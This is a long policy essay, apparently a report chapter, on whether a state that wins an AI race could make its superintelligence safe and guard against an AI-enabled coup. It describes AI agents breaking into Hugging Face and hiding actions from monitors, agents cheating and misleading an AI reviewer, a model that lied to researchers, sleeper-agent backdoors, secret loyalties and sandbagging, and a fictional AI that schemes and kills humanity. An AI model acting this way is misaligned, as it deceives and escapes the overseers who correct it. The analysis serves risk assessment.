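Anthropic's risk ratings stayed low in the summer of 2026 but began to rise. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the document that describes how the company tested the model, rates alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no new concerning alignment properties. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's verdict that the risk is very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1,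 published after the summer's disclosures, Anthropic attributed a change in its assessment to "increased uncertainty" about how models behave in cyber tests.

These ratings deserve some weight because Anthropic has seen far more of its models' behaviour than any outsider and has published findings that count against it. But like any company rating its own product, it has a commercial interest in the result.

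Anthropic's reasons for the Opus 4.6 rating would only partly apply to a superintelligence. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals. It also thought that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, and it relied on monitoring, security controls and audits. A superintelligence would be good enough at deception, so the second reason would no longer apply. The first would be weaker, because the evidence about the system's goals comes from tests in which it could deceive the testers. Monitoring would still be a safeguard only if the monitors could keep up with the system.

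Anthropic's "very low risk" rating applies to one model, with its present abilities, run by a company that can withdraw it. People often mistake the rating for a judgement on alignment methods in general. A winning state could accept all of Anthropic's ratings and still have no estimate of the risk from its own system.

### What experts estimate

The most widely cited survey on this risk is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. It was conducted in the autumn of 2023. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. Another was how likely the same outcome was to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems",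 and the median answer was 10 percent.

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, so its probability should be no higher. But different groups of respondents answered the two questions, and the wording evidently affected what came to mind. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that between 38 and 51.4 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of such a disaster. The paper bases the 15 percent risk in its model on survey results of this kind.

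Forecasting panels have given lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts debated with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2 and 12 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several benchmarks. That is a reason to give their low estimates less weight, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the danger.

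These figures don't estimate the danger to a state that has just won a contest, because the survey questions cover every way the future might go, including those in which nobody builds superintelligence for many decades or a cautious international project builds it. Rendall and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave AI only a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Their answers therefore give a lot of weight to a distant future in which alignment research would have had a long time to improve.

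An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and expects no catastrophe without it. The risk if it arrives is then 10 percent. Suppose the researcher also thinks that, if it arrives, there is a 25 percent chance that a contest between great powers will be involved, and that catastrophe is three times as likely with such a contest as without one. The risk is then about 7 percent without a contest and 20 percent with one. The researcher could consistently answer "5 percent" to the survey and "20 percent" to the adviser.

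A survey about human extinction also leaves out failures that destroy the winner's government but spare most of humanity. Counting them would raise the estimate of the winner's risk. On the other hand, some respondents may have been thinking of terrorists who use AI to make a pandemic, which is not a loss of control in the sense that matters here. Machine-learning researchers know how models work, but few have studied war or how governments behave under threat.

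Surveys are still useful for checking an adviser's estimate. An adviser who puts the winner's risk at 0.1 percent has to explain why a contest would be so much safer than most experts think the future is in general, while one who puts it at 95 percent has to explain what the great majority of experts have missed.

### From today's models to superintelligence

Some of this evidence may make the future look worse than it will be. The most serious incident happened with safeguards off, in a test that rewarded breaking in. The agents also failed partly through poor judgement, spending days trying to defeat a grader that didn't exist. A more capable system would probably understand its situation and its operators' wishes better, and so avoid many such accidents. Developers have also shown they can reduce bad behaviour substantially once they know what to look for.

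Other evidence may make the future look better than it will be. Researchers learned what the Hugging Face agents were doing largely because the agents wrote out their reasoning in words people could follow and did not try to disguise it. Schoen and colleagues warn that written reasoning will become weaker evidence as models move away from ordinary English. Current models have also had little chance to gain anything lasting by deception, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system that could defeat an army would behave.

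The evidence about people is probably the most applicable to a future superintelligence. Models will change a great deal before anyone builds one, but the organisations in charge of it will still have duty officers who hesitate to stop an expensive run and managers who never hear what another team has seen. OpenAI's staff made those mistakes in peacetime, at a company that had invested heavily in monitoring, and another company lost some private data as a result. If the winning state's staff made them with a system that was already running its defences, they might not get a chance to correct them.

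Alignment research is currently good at finding and reducing faults in models that people can still inspect and switch off, but poor at predicting new faults. OpenAI learned how its research model would behave with its safeguards off and an impossible task to complete only by investigating after the break-in. An adviser could look for signs that this has changed, such as a developer correctly stating in advance how a more capable model will behave under those conditions. If outsiders with unrestricted access confirmed such predictions for several generations of models, a winning state would have some grounds for trusting its own model.

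## Whether victory gives the winner time to make its system safe

Checking a developer's predictions over several generations of models would take years. A state in a close contest doesn't have that time, but it might after winning. Its rivals created the pressure to hurry, so once they have stopped or fallen far behind, the state can do the safety work it put off during the race.

As part of his case for racing, Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that lead for extra alignment work. He wrote that a lead of one or two years would be far better for this than a lead of a month or two. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that democracies first gain the upper hand and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation.

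By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI development before anyone had won. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He added that the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

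Victory might even be the surest way to end the race. A treaty between equals lasts only while each side trusts the other not to cheat. A state with a decisive military advantage could close its rivals' laboratories, inspect their data centres and then spend ten years making its own system safe. Self-interest would be reason enough to do this if the state cared more about its own survival than about speed.

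### What the winner already has running

How much the extra time helps depends on how the state won. A state that crippled its rival's project before anyone had superintelligence gets the full benefit of the delay, but one that won by using superintelligence has already taken most of the risk that the delay was supposed to reduce. The winner of a race under threat may benefit more than that, because its system may still be in the laboratory.

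Extra time can't undo an AI system's escape. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to set up lasting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that survive their owners' attempts to remove them. If a government discovered after its victory that its own system had set up such a network, it would have to fight that system, and pausing work on the next one would not help.

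If the system is in use but still obeys orders, the winner could withdraw it for repairs. OpenAI tried something like this on a small scale after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped its strongest models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of jobs were still waiting for safer environments in mid-August, and that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring added 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

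OpenAI lost research time, whereas a winning state would be weakening its defences against an enemy it had just defeated. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Once a state relied on AI in this way, withdrawing its best system would leave something weaker to protect its networks. An older version might be good enough if the loser's programme had been destroyed, but it would be a poor defence against a rival that had lost narrowly and was still developing its own system.

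### How many months there are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months on average. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both are best treated as rough. They also cover only released models. The leading developers have better unreleased ones, so the real gap could be longer.

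Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and that months are the wrong measure of the lead. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly does the work of staff, because a country with more of it can run more AI researchers, more experiments at once and, if necessary, more AI workers for the military. On this view, the United States could slow down and let China narrow the gap in research without losing its ability to pull ahead again.

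This works better for a country at peace than for one that has won by fighting. A war could destroy data centres and cut off chip supplies from Taiwan, so the nine-to-one ratio might not last. Parrack also considers whether China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. A winner that had already merged its companies' projects would avoid this problem.

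A winning state may be able to spend only part of its lead on safety, though people often count all of it. Suppose a state wins with a lead of seven months. It spends two of them disarming the loser and taking over its laboratories, with its own system in constant use. Its leaders also insist on keeping two months in reserve so that the loser cannot draw level. That leaves three months for safety, less than half the lead.

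Three months might be enough if AI did the work. Suppose that making the system safe would take human researchers 30 months, and that AI can do a share *a* of the work ten times as fast while the rest stays at the human pace. The whole job then takes

30(1 − a) + 3a months.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 30 months |
| 50% | 16.5 months |
| 80% | 8.4 months |
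| 90% | 5.7 months |
| All | 3 months |

The work that AI can't speed up soon takes up most of the time. Even if AI speeds up 90 percent of the work, the whole job takes almost twice as long as this winner has. Amodei's extra year would be enough if AI could speed up two-thirds of the work, and two extra years would be enough if it could speed up a little over a fifth.

The 30 months are invented, and people who have thought hard about the real figure disagree. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. He thinks America's lead over China is far shorter than that. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research now and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only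 if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing. If he is right, the winner in the example has far less time than it needs. Only a state that had stopped its rivals for years would have enough, and it would have had to stop them without using the system it was afraid of.

### Whether the lead survives theft

A paused system is still worth stealing, and a longer pause gives spies more chances to copy it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If spies have a 5 percent chance of copying the system in any month, their chance of success is 14 percent over three months, 46 percent over a year and 71 percent over two years. A winner that took Amodei's extra two years would therefore need much better security than one that took three months.

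OpenAI's recent experience suggests that such security is hard to achieve. In the autumn it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments it had just strengthened. The agents found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same exercise exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's machines. OpenAI fixed what it found, which made it safer. But hostile intelligence services can run the same kind of search and keep the flaws they find secret.

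Theft matters less if the winner has also destroyed or seized the loser's chips. By Parrack's ratio, a rival that stole a copy and still had all its computing power could run only a ninth as many copies as the winner. That might not be enough to win a war, but the rival government would have its own superintelligence, with whatever flaws the original had, and strong reason to use it immediately.

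### Whether AI can do the safety research

The best evidence that AI could shorten the work comes from an August 2026 experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten known faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could build on one another's results.

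The agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five public tests of each fault. Chen and colleagues kept another test hidden to check whether the model's behaviour had really changed. On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 an hour for the people. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people could submit an idea only once, without seeing how it performed, while the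 agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

A winner would have to align a system more capable than the ones doing the research, and one part of the study tested a similar case. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The data raised that version's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. The result is impressive for 60 hours' work, though the early version had already received some alignment training, and the gap in general ability between the two models is small. A state could keep the gap that small only by building its superintelligence in many short steps, which might no longer be possible after an intelligence explosion.

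The study's main limit, reflected in its title, is that researchers already know how to measure all ten faults. When a fault is new, or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it, the agents have no test results to improve. Other faults may appear only after days of continuous work, and an agent can't try hundreds of remedies if each trial takes a week. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They also did not test whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a military system would undergo.

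Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and excluded those attempts, so the cheating did not affect the reported results. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their plans. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

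In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated research could persuade a government that a dangerous system was safe even if none of the research agents meant any harm. They worry more about honest mistakes than cheating. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Later experiments usually expose mistakes in physics, but a mistake in alignment may not be discovered until the system is released.

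A large body of evidence can make this worse if the studies in it look more independent than they are. Suppose five studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If they fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that they all share a false assumption that hides the flaw, perhaps because copies of one model designed them. The chance that all five miss the flaw is then about 5 percent, more than 150 times as high, and a sixth study by the same model would barely reduce it.

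A winner with ten years could have people recheck the agents' work, bring in outside critics and build rival research teams on different models, while one with three months would have to take most of the evidence on trust. So automated research helps most when there is already plenty of time, and it is a weaker substitute for time than its speed suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI's alignment plan once depended on building an automated researcher of about human ability. The results from August make that plan look more practical for known faults, but it is still unclear who would check the researcher's conclusions about unknown ones.

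### Who would choose to wait

The winning government would have to decide to use the time to make its system safe. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that China's state-run *Global Times* also objected, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both responses came while the contest was still open, and a president who had won it might think differently.

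Even without rivals, the winner would face pressure to move quickly. Amodei opens his September essay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A government that held back a superintelligence would hear from families hoping for such cures, and from generals and finance ministers with their own requests. Each month of delay would have identifiable victims, and nobody could show that the delay had prevented a disaster. Most of the officials deciding would owe their positions to a policy of speed, and they might well be taking advice from the system they were thinking of switching off.

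The leading companies' conduct offers some evidence of how such decisions turn out. These companies have commercial rather than military rivals, but they also have to weigh a possible danger against a lead.

OpenAI has shown that a developer will pause training and hold back a model. In August it paused a central part of the training of models it meant to release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to release in October, because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to the company. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a harsher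 account from *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the model ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers during internal tests.

Giving up a flagship product is a real sacrifice and some evidence against the sceptics' view that companies will never slow down, but the delays were short. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October. Later that month it released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which also met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the higher of two levels at which its rules require extra safeguards. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that those rules require a halt in development until the company has specified suitable safeguards, so a halt can end as soon as it specifies them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI released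 GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back the previous version and a few days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

Two months may have been enough for OpenAI to repair the fault it had found. The company says Terra stays within its task more reliably than its predecessor did. But outside checks lagged behind the releases. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

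Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would now delay only if it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors.

An advocate of racing could reasonably welcome this. A company that will wait when it is well ahead is behaving as Aschenbrenner hoped a country would, and a state that had won would meet the condition. But somebody has to judge whether a lead is significant, and a company or government that wants to continue can always find a rival that looks close. The change also shows that a promise made in calm conditions may be revised when competition grows. A state that planned in peacetime to spend its lead on safety could revise its plan just as easily, and nobody could hold it to the original.

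Anthropic supports a slower pace but still does not support a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the view of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. Lifland quotes him as still considering a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This would be a high bar for stopping a winner's program, since its leaders would seldom have proof that safety was impossible, only doubts about whether they had achieved it.

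### Two endings to one story

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese competitor that has stolen an earlier model is about two months behind. A small committee of officials and executives has to choose whether to keep using Agent-4.

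In one ending of AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. The government gives the successor more and more authority because China's system is improving too. The American and Chinese systems eventually reach an agreement, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone.

In the other ending, the committee slows down. OpenBrain cuts the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the system lying and returns to an older model whose reasoning people can read. The government transfers other American companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, which gives the company time for this work. Within months, OpenBrain has a superintelligence that does what its operators want.

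Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose both outcomes, so the comparison can't show how likely either is. It is more useful as a list of what has to go right for a slowdown to succeed. The developers notice the fault before Agent-4 can act on it, the older model is good enough to keep them in the race, and the alignment problem takes months rather than years to solve. The winner also has spare computing power at home that it can take over without a fight. If any one of these conditions were missing, the same decision to slow down could fail. Even when they all hold, the United States ends the race with the few people on the committee in command of its superintelligence.

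## Whether a small group could use the system to seize the state

Even if the safety engineers succeed, as they do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, someone must still direct the system. At this step, an adviser can assume that alignment has worked completely and ask who gives the orders. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters.

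### From foreign armies to fellow citizens

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful coup would become far more likely, because an advantage over foreign armies would also be an advantage at home. They also conclude that liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

This argument has a gap, because the advantage over foreign armies belongs to the whole state, whereas a coup sets one part of the state against the rest. A project director who commands the system but no troops would face the same armed forces that had just won the war. His chances would depend heavily on whether those forces take their orders through the system.

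In other respects a coup needs much less than a foreign war. The plotters only have to stop most of the army from moving for a few days, not destroy it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Plotters also already know the buildings, the guards and the computer networks, and their opponents are unlikely to threaten them with nuclear retaliation. A system too weak to disarm a nuclear rival might therefore be strong enough for a coup.

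Better alignment may even increase this danger, because plotters can count on a system that reliably obeys. Poor alignment does not protect against a coup either, since, as Forethought points out, a group might stage one with a system that only pretended to be loyal, and then lose power to it. If the winner dominated other states, whoever seized its government would dominate them too.

### How often coups happen

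*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, about seven and a half a year, of which 227 succeeded. A coup attempt here means that soldiers or other members of the state apparatus illegally and openly tried to unseat the chief executive. It is successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup that deposed President Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure.

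*Powell-Thyne coup data (V2015.09.30)* documents a later version of the dataset and lists 474 events. That implies fewer than four new attempts a year after 2010, though changes to older entries may explain part of the drop. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger to the data and warned that substantial revisions were coming.

Rich democracies account for very few of these events. French generals in Algiers tried to seize power in 1961, and Spanish officers in Madrid tried in 1981, but both attempts collapsed within days. Suppose an adviser finds no successful coup in 25 rich democracies over 60 years. With those 1,500 country-years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2 percent a year at 95 percent confidence, or about 2 percent over a decade.

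That figure leaves out power grabs by the sitting leader, who would be one of the people most likely to seize the state in a democracy that had just won a contest for superintelligence. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events in which a sitting leader took extra power, because their definition covers only attempts to unseat the leader. A president who used the system to close the legislature would not appear in their data.

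The low rate also depends on people whom AI could replace. Forethought says military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. In December 2024, for example, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but within hours legislators got into the building and voted to lift the decree. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's coup attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the army, according to Powell and Thyne.

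A plot is also harder to hide when it needs more accomplices. If each person the plotters approach has a 5 percent chance of reporting them, a plot that needs 50 people has about an 8 percent chance of staying secret, compared with 86 percent for a plot that needs three.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A general who wants to seize the capital today has to win over colonels, who have to win over captains, and somewhere below them soldiers have to be willing to point rifles at their own parliament. Forethought describes how automation could remove these people from the process:

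1. Tension with a rival pushes a government to replace soldiers with robots quickly.
2. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders.
3. Developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, without settling which comes first.
4. He orders them to do something illegal, and at least some of them comply.

No soldier is left in the chain of command to refuse orders. Civil servants who might have leaked the plan have lost their jobs to similar systems, and a general strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work. The leader can then replace his own allies, who in an ordinary dictatorship would be the people most able to overthrow him.

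The best place to look for warning signs is the model spec, the document that sets out how developers want an AI system to behave. An inspector should check how a military system is supposed to respond when a commander gives an illegal order. It would be a bad sign if the spec didn't cover this, if the government refused to show it to legislators, or if someone had recently changed it at a leader's request. A steady fall in the number of human officers between the leader and the weapons would also be a warning sign.

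Forethought recommends training military systems to refuse unlawful orders and dividing command of them. Each officer might control only a small group of machines, so a leader could assemble a large force only by persuading many officers. Or a large group of machines might act only on orders that several officials approved, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Forethought more tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home. It would also add a remote off switch that does not rely on the AI's own judgement.

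Training a system to refuse unlawful orders is hard because somebody has to decide what the law means in a constitutional crisis. If the system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those writers gain enormous power. If it defers completely to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that awarded itself the president's powers, but a perfectly deferential AI army would obey it. If the system interprets the rules for itself, a leader with a good AI lawyer may find a loophole. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the rules in advance against a very large number of cases, including absurd ones.

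Copies of one system may also fail together, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so an argument that gets one robot to obey an illegal order might work on the whole army.

A system that sometimes disobeys its commander is also harder to command, which matters to a state worried about losing control. Its developers have to be sure that it will disobey only when it should. A government may reasonably want both obedience and principled refusal, but training that strengthens one can weaken the other.

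### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group that has been built into an AI system. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI systems, and orders them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on. A few generations later, the army buys robots that run on one of the model's successors. The robots pass every test and follow the chain of command until he tells them to stop following it.

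At present, someone who wanted to make an AI model secretly loyal to them would need skilled engineers, any of whom might talk. Forethought thinks it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model today without anyone noticing. Automated research would remove the need for engineers, and the finished robots would remove the need for sympathetic soldiers. Because one compromised model could supply an entire workforce, it could have far more reach than a human spy in a single office.

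Researchers have already built simple hidden dispositions into models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. The fourth team could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

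This is encouraging if auditors get full access, but they may not. A developer with far better AI than its auditors could also hide a loyalty more skilfully than Marks and his colleagues did. Detection methods will improve too, but nobody knows whether they will improve faster than methods of hiding loyalties.

An auditor without proof could still look for circumstantial signs of a hidden loyalty, such as unexplained training runs, unrecorded use of the models by executives, or a model that performs worse for some users than for others. Forethought recommends making such a loyalty harder to plant by splitting development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and giving auditors the model, its training data, and the code's change history.

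It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. A fingerprint can expose later tampering but not a loyalty that someone planted during training, so audits are still necessary. If the armed forces buy AI from several projects, no single compromised supplier can control all their weapons. This protection fails if the suppliers have all used one project's AI to design their products.

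### Exclusive access to dangerous capabilities

A group might not need loyal robots already in place if it alone could use the best AI. Forethought expects rising costs, faster progress and government mergers to reduce the number of leading projects. Inside each project, security rules could keep ordinary staff away from the most dangerous capabilities while executives and senior officials exempted themselves. Once AI did the research, the project might employ hardly any human researchers who needed access.

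The system would then provide the expert help that plotters normally have to recruit. It could hack the armed forces' AI systems, taking over some and disabling the rest. This would be easier if one project's AI had designed most of those systems in a hurry, because they would probably share flaws. The plotters' system could also design small drones and run the factories that made them, so the plotters could build a private army without engineers or factory workers who might report it.

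The system could also help with a more traditional coup, which often succeeds because people believe it already has succeeded. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all those officers at once that the army supports the coup.

A small group building a secret army to seize the state would need materials, electricity and factory space, which are hard to hide from satellites and tax inspectors even if all the design work happens in a data centre. Deceiving officers who already trust one adviser would require far less, and officers could come to depend on that adviser without anyone intending a coup.

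The main warning sign is a gap between the AI capabilities a project's leaders can use and those available to anyone else. Officials could ask how much computing power goes to work that only one or two people can describe, and how long the best model runs before outsiders learn of it. A leader may demand unmonitored access only to be more productive, but granting it removes the records that would reveal bad intentions.

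Forethought proposes giving several independent bodies the same access, including auditors, project staff and legislators from all major parties. Defenders should use the best hacking AI to repair military networks before anyone can turn it against them. Inspectors should judge a factory by what it could make, because one that produces general-purpose robots might switch quickly to weapons. Each new user could leak or misuse the capability, so Forethought would keep weapons research out of public hands but have more than one branch of government oversee it.

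These dangers can also make each other worse. Obedient AI researchers could plant a secret loyalty in a model, which could deliberately perform poorly for everyone except its master. Auditors might then conclude that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

### What conflict adds

War weakens many of these safeguards at once. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing state to develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input. Legislators cannot question the director of a project they don't know about, and an engineer who tells a journalist about a suspicious order may go to prison.

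A government at war also has good reasons to merge its AI companies, because it could pool their chips and guard them better. But the merger removes the outside experts best able to find a secret loyalty. Forethought warns that a single project could become the only body able to audit its own models, and that the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalty. With several projects of similar ability, one project's systems could monitor another's.

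Emergencies shorten the chain of command. Officers who would insist on a year of testing in peacetime may accept robots they have doubts about if they expect an invasion. A rule that requires five signatures causes a dangerous delay when missiles are on the way, so a wartime government may suspend it. The rule will not automatically come back into force after the victory.

The conflict could also provide a motive. Some officers may decide that elected politicians are about to waste a victory that many people died to win, or a project director may decide that those politicians can't be trusted with superintelligence. Either could sincerely believe that seizing power would protect the country.

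### Whether victory protects a government

Some research suggests that war, or winning one, makes governments safer. In *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (1995), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson studied leaders who took their states into international wars between 1816 and 1975. War put their hold on office at risk, and defeat and heavy losses increased that risk. Long experience in office gave some protection to authoritarian leaders and less to democratic ones. A leader who wins with few losses should therefore face relatively little risk of losing office.

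This finding is about whether leaders keep their jobs. It does not reassure a legislature that fears its own leader, and may even be a reason for concern, because a triumphant president with a superintelligence would be harder to resist. If the winning state had lost several cities, victory might not even help its leader stay in office as it usually does.

 

In *When War Helps Civil–Military Relations* (2016), Varun Piplani and Caitlin Talmadge found that states in prolonged interstate conflicts face a lower risk of coups. One plausible reason is that officers at the front are far from the capital and depend on the government for supplies. Robots and project directors need not be at the front, and a race under threat may involve no prolonged fighting. Any protection gained by keeping the army busy should also fade after the war. Both studies could justify a lower estimate of the risk of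 an ordinary coup by generals, but they give little reason to lower the estimate for an AI-enabled coup.

### Beria and the bomb

The Soviet Union once put one man in charge of both its most powerful weapons project and its security police. Lavrentiy Beria had run the police since 1938, and in August 1945 Stalin also gave him the atomic project. He left the police post a few months later but was still overseeing the atomic project when he regained it after Stalin's death in March 1953, as the new leadership merged the security and interior ministries under him.

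Beria's colleagues feared that he would use the police against them. Nikita Khrushchev and Georgy Malenkov secretly won over the other leaders and turned to the army, which Beria did not control. On 26 June 1953 armed officers under Marshal Zhukov arrested him at a meeting in the Kremlin, whose guards answered to his ministry. Army units moved into Moscow in case his troops tried to free him. Participants' memoirs disagree on details, but he lost all power quickly. A court had him shot that December. The weapons project carried on after his arrest and tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953.

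The bomb could not protect Beria from arrest by his colleagues, because it could not be used to detect a plot or arrest a rival. His police could have done both, but they were people, and his colleagues got past them. A superintelligence that served one man might have detected the conspirators' meetings, predicted the arrest and commanded guards that no one could sneak officers past.

The case also gives some reason for hope. Rivals inside a government have strong reasons to act against anyone who gathers too much power, and they can succeed if another armed organisation exists and they can reach its commanders unobserved. An adviser can check whether a winning state has such an organisation, with weapons and radios that don't depend on the system.

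### One Western project or several

Keeping several AI projects independent would preserve some of that rivalry but could also make the contest more dangerous. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses both effects.

A single project would end the race between Western companies and could put more money into security. If it also combined their chips and moved faster, it might build a longer lead over China and have more time to pause before superintelligence. Having several projects also gives more chances for someone to build a system that escapes.

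None of these benefits is certain. China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the model. Bureaucracy could slow the single project, and a government that had created the project to beat China might find pausing politically difficult. Regulation could restrain a race between companies without merging them, and rival companies sometimes try to look safer than one another or expose each other's mistakes.

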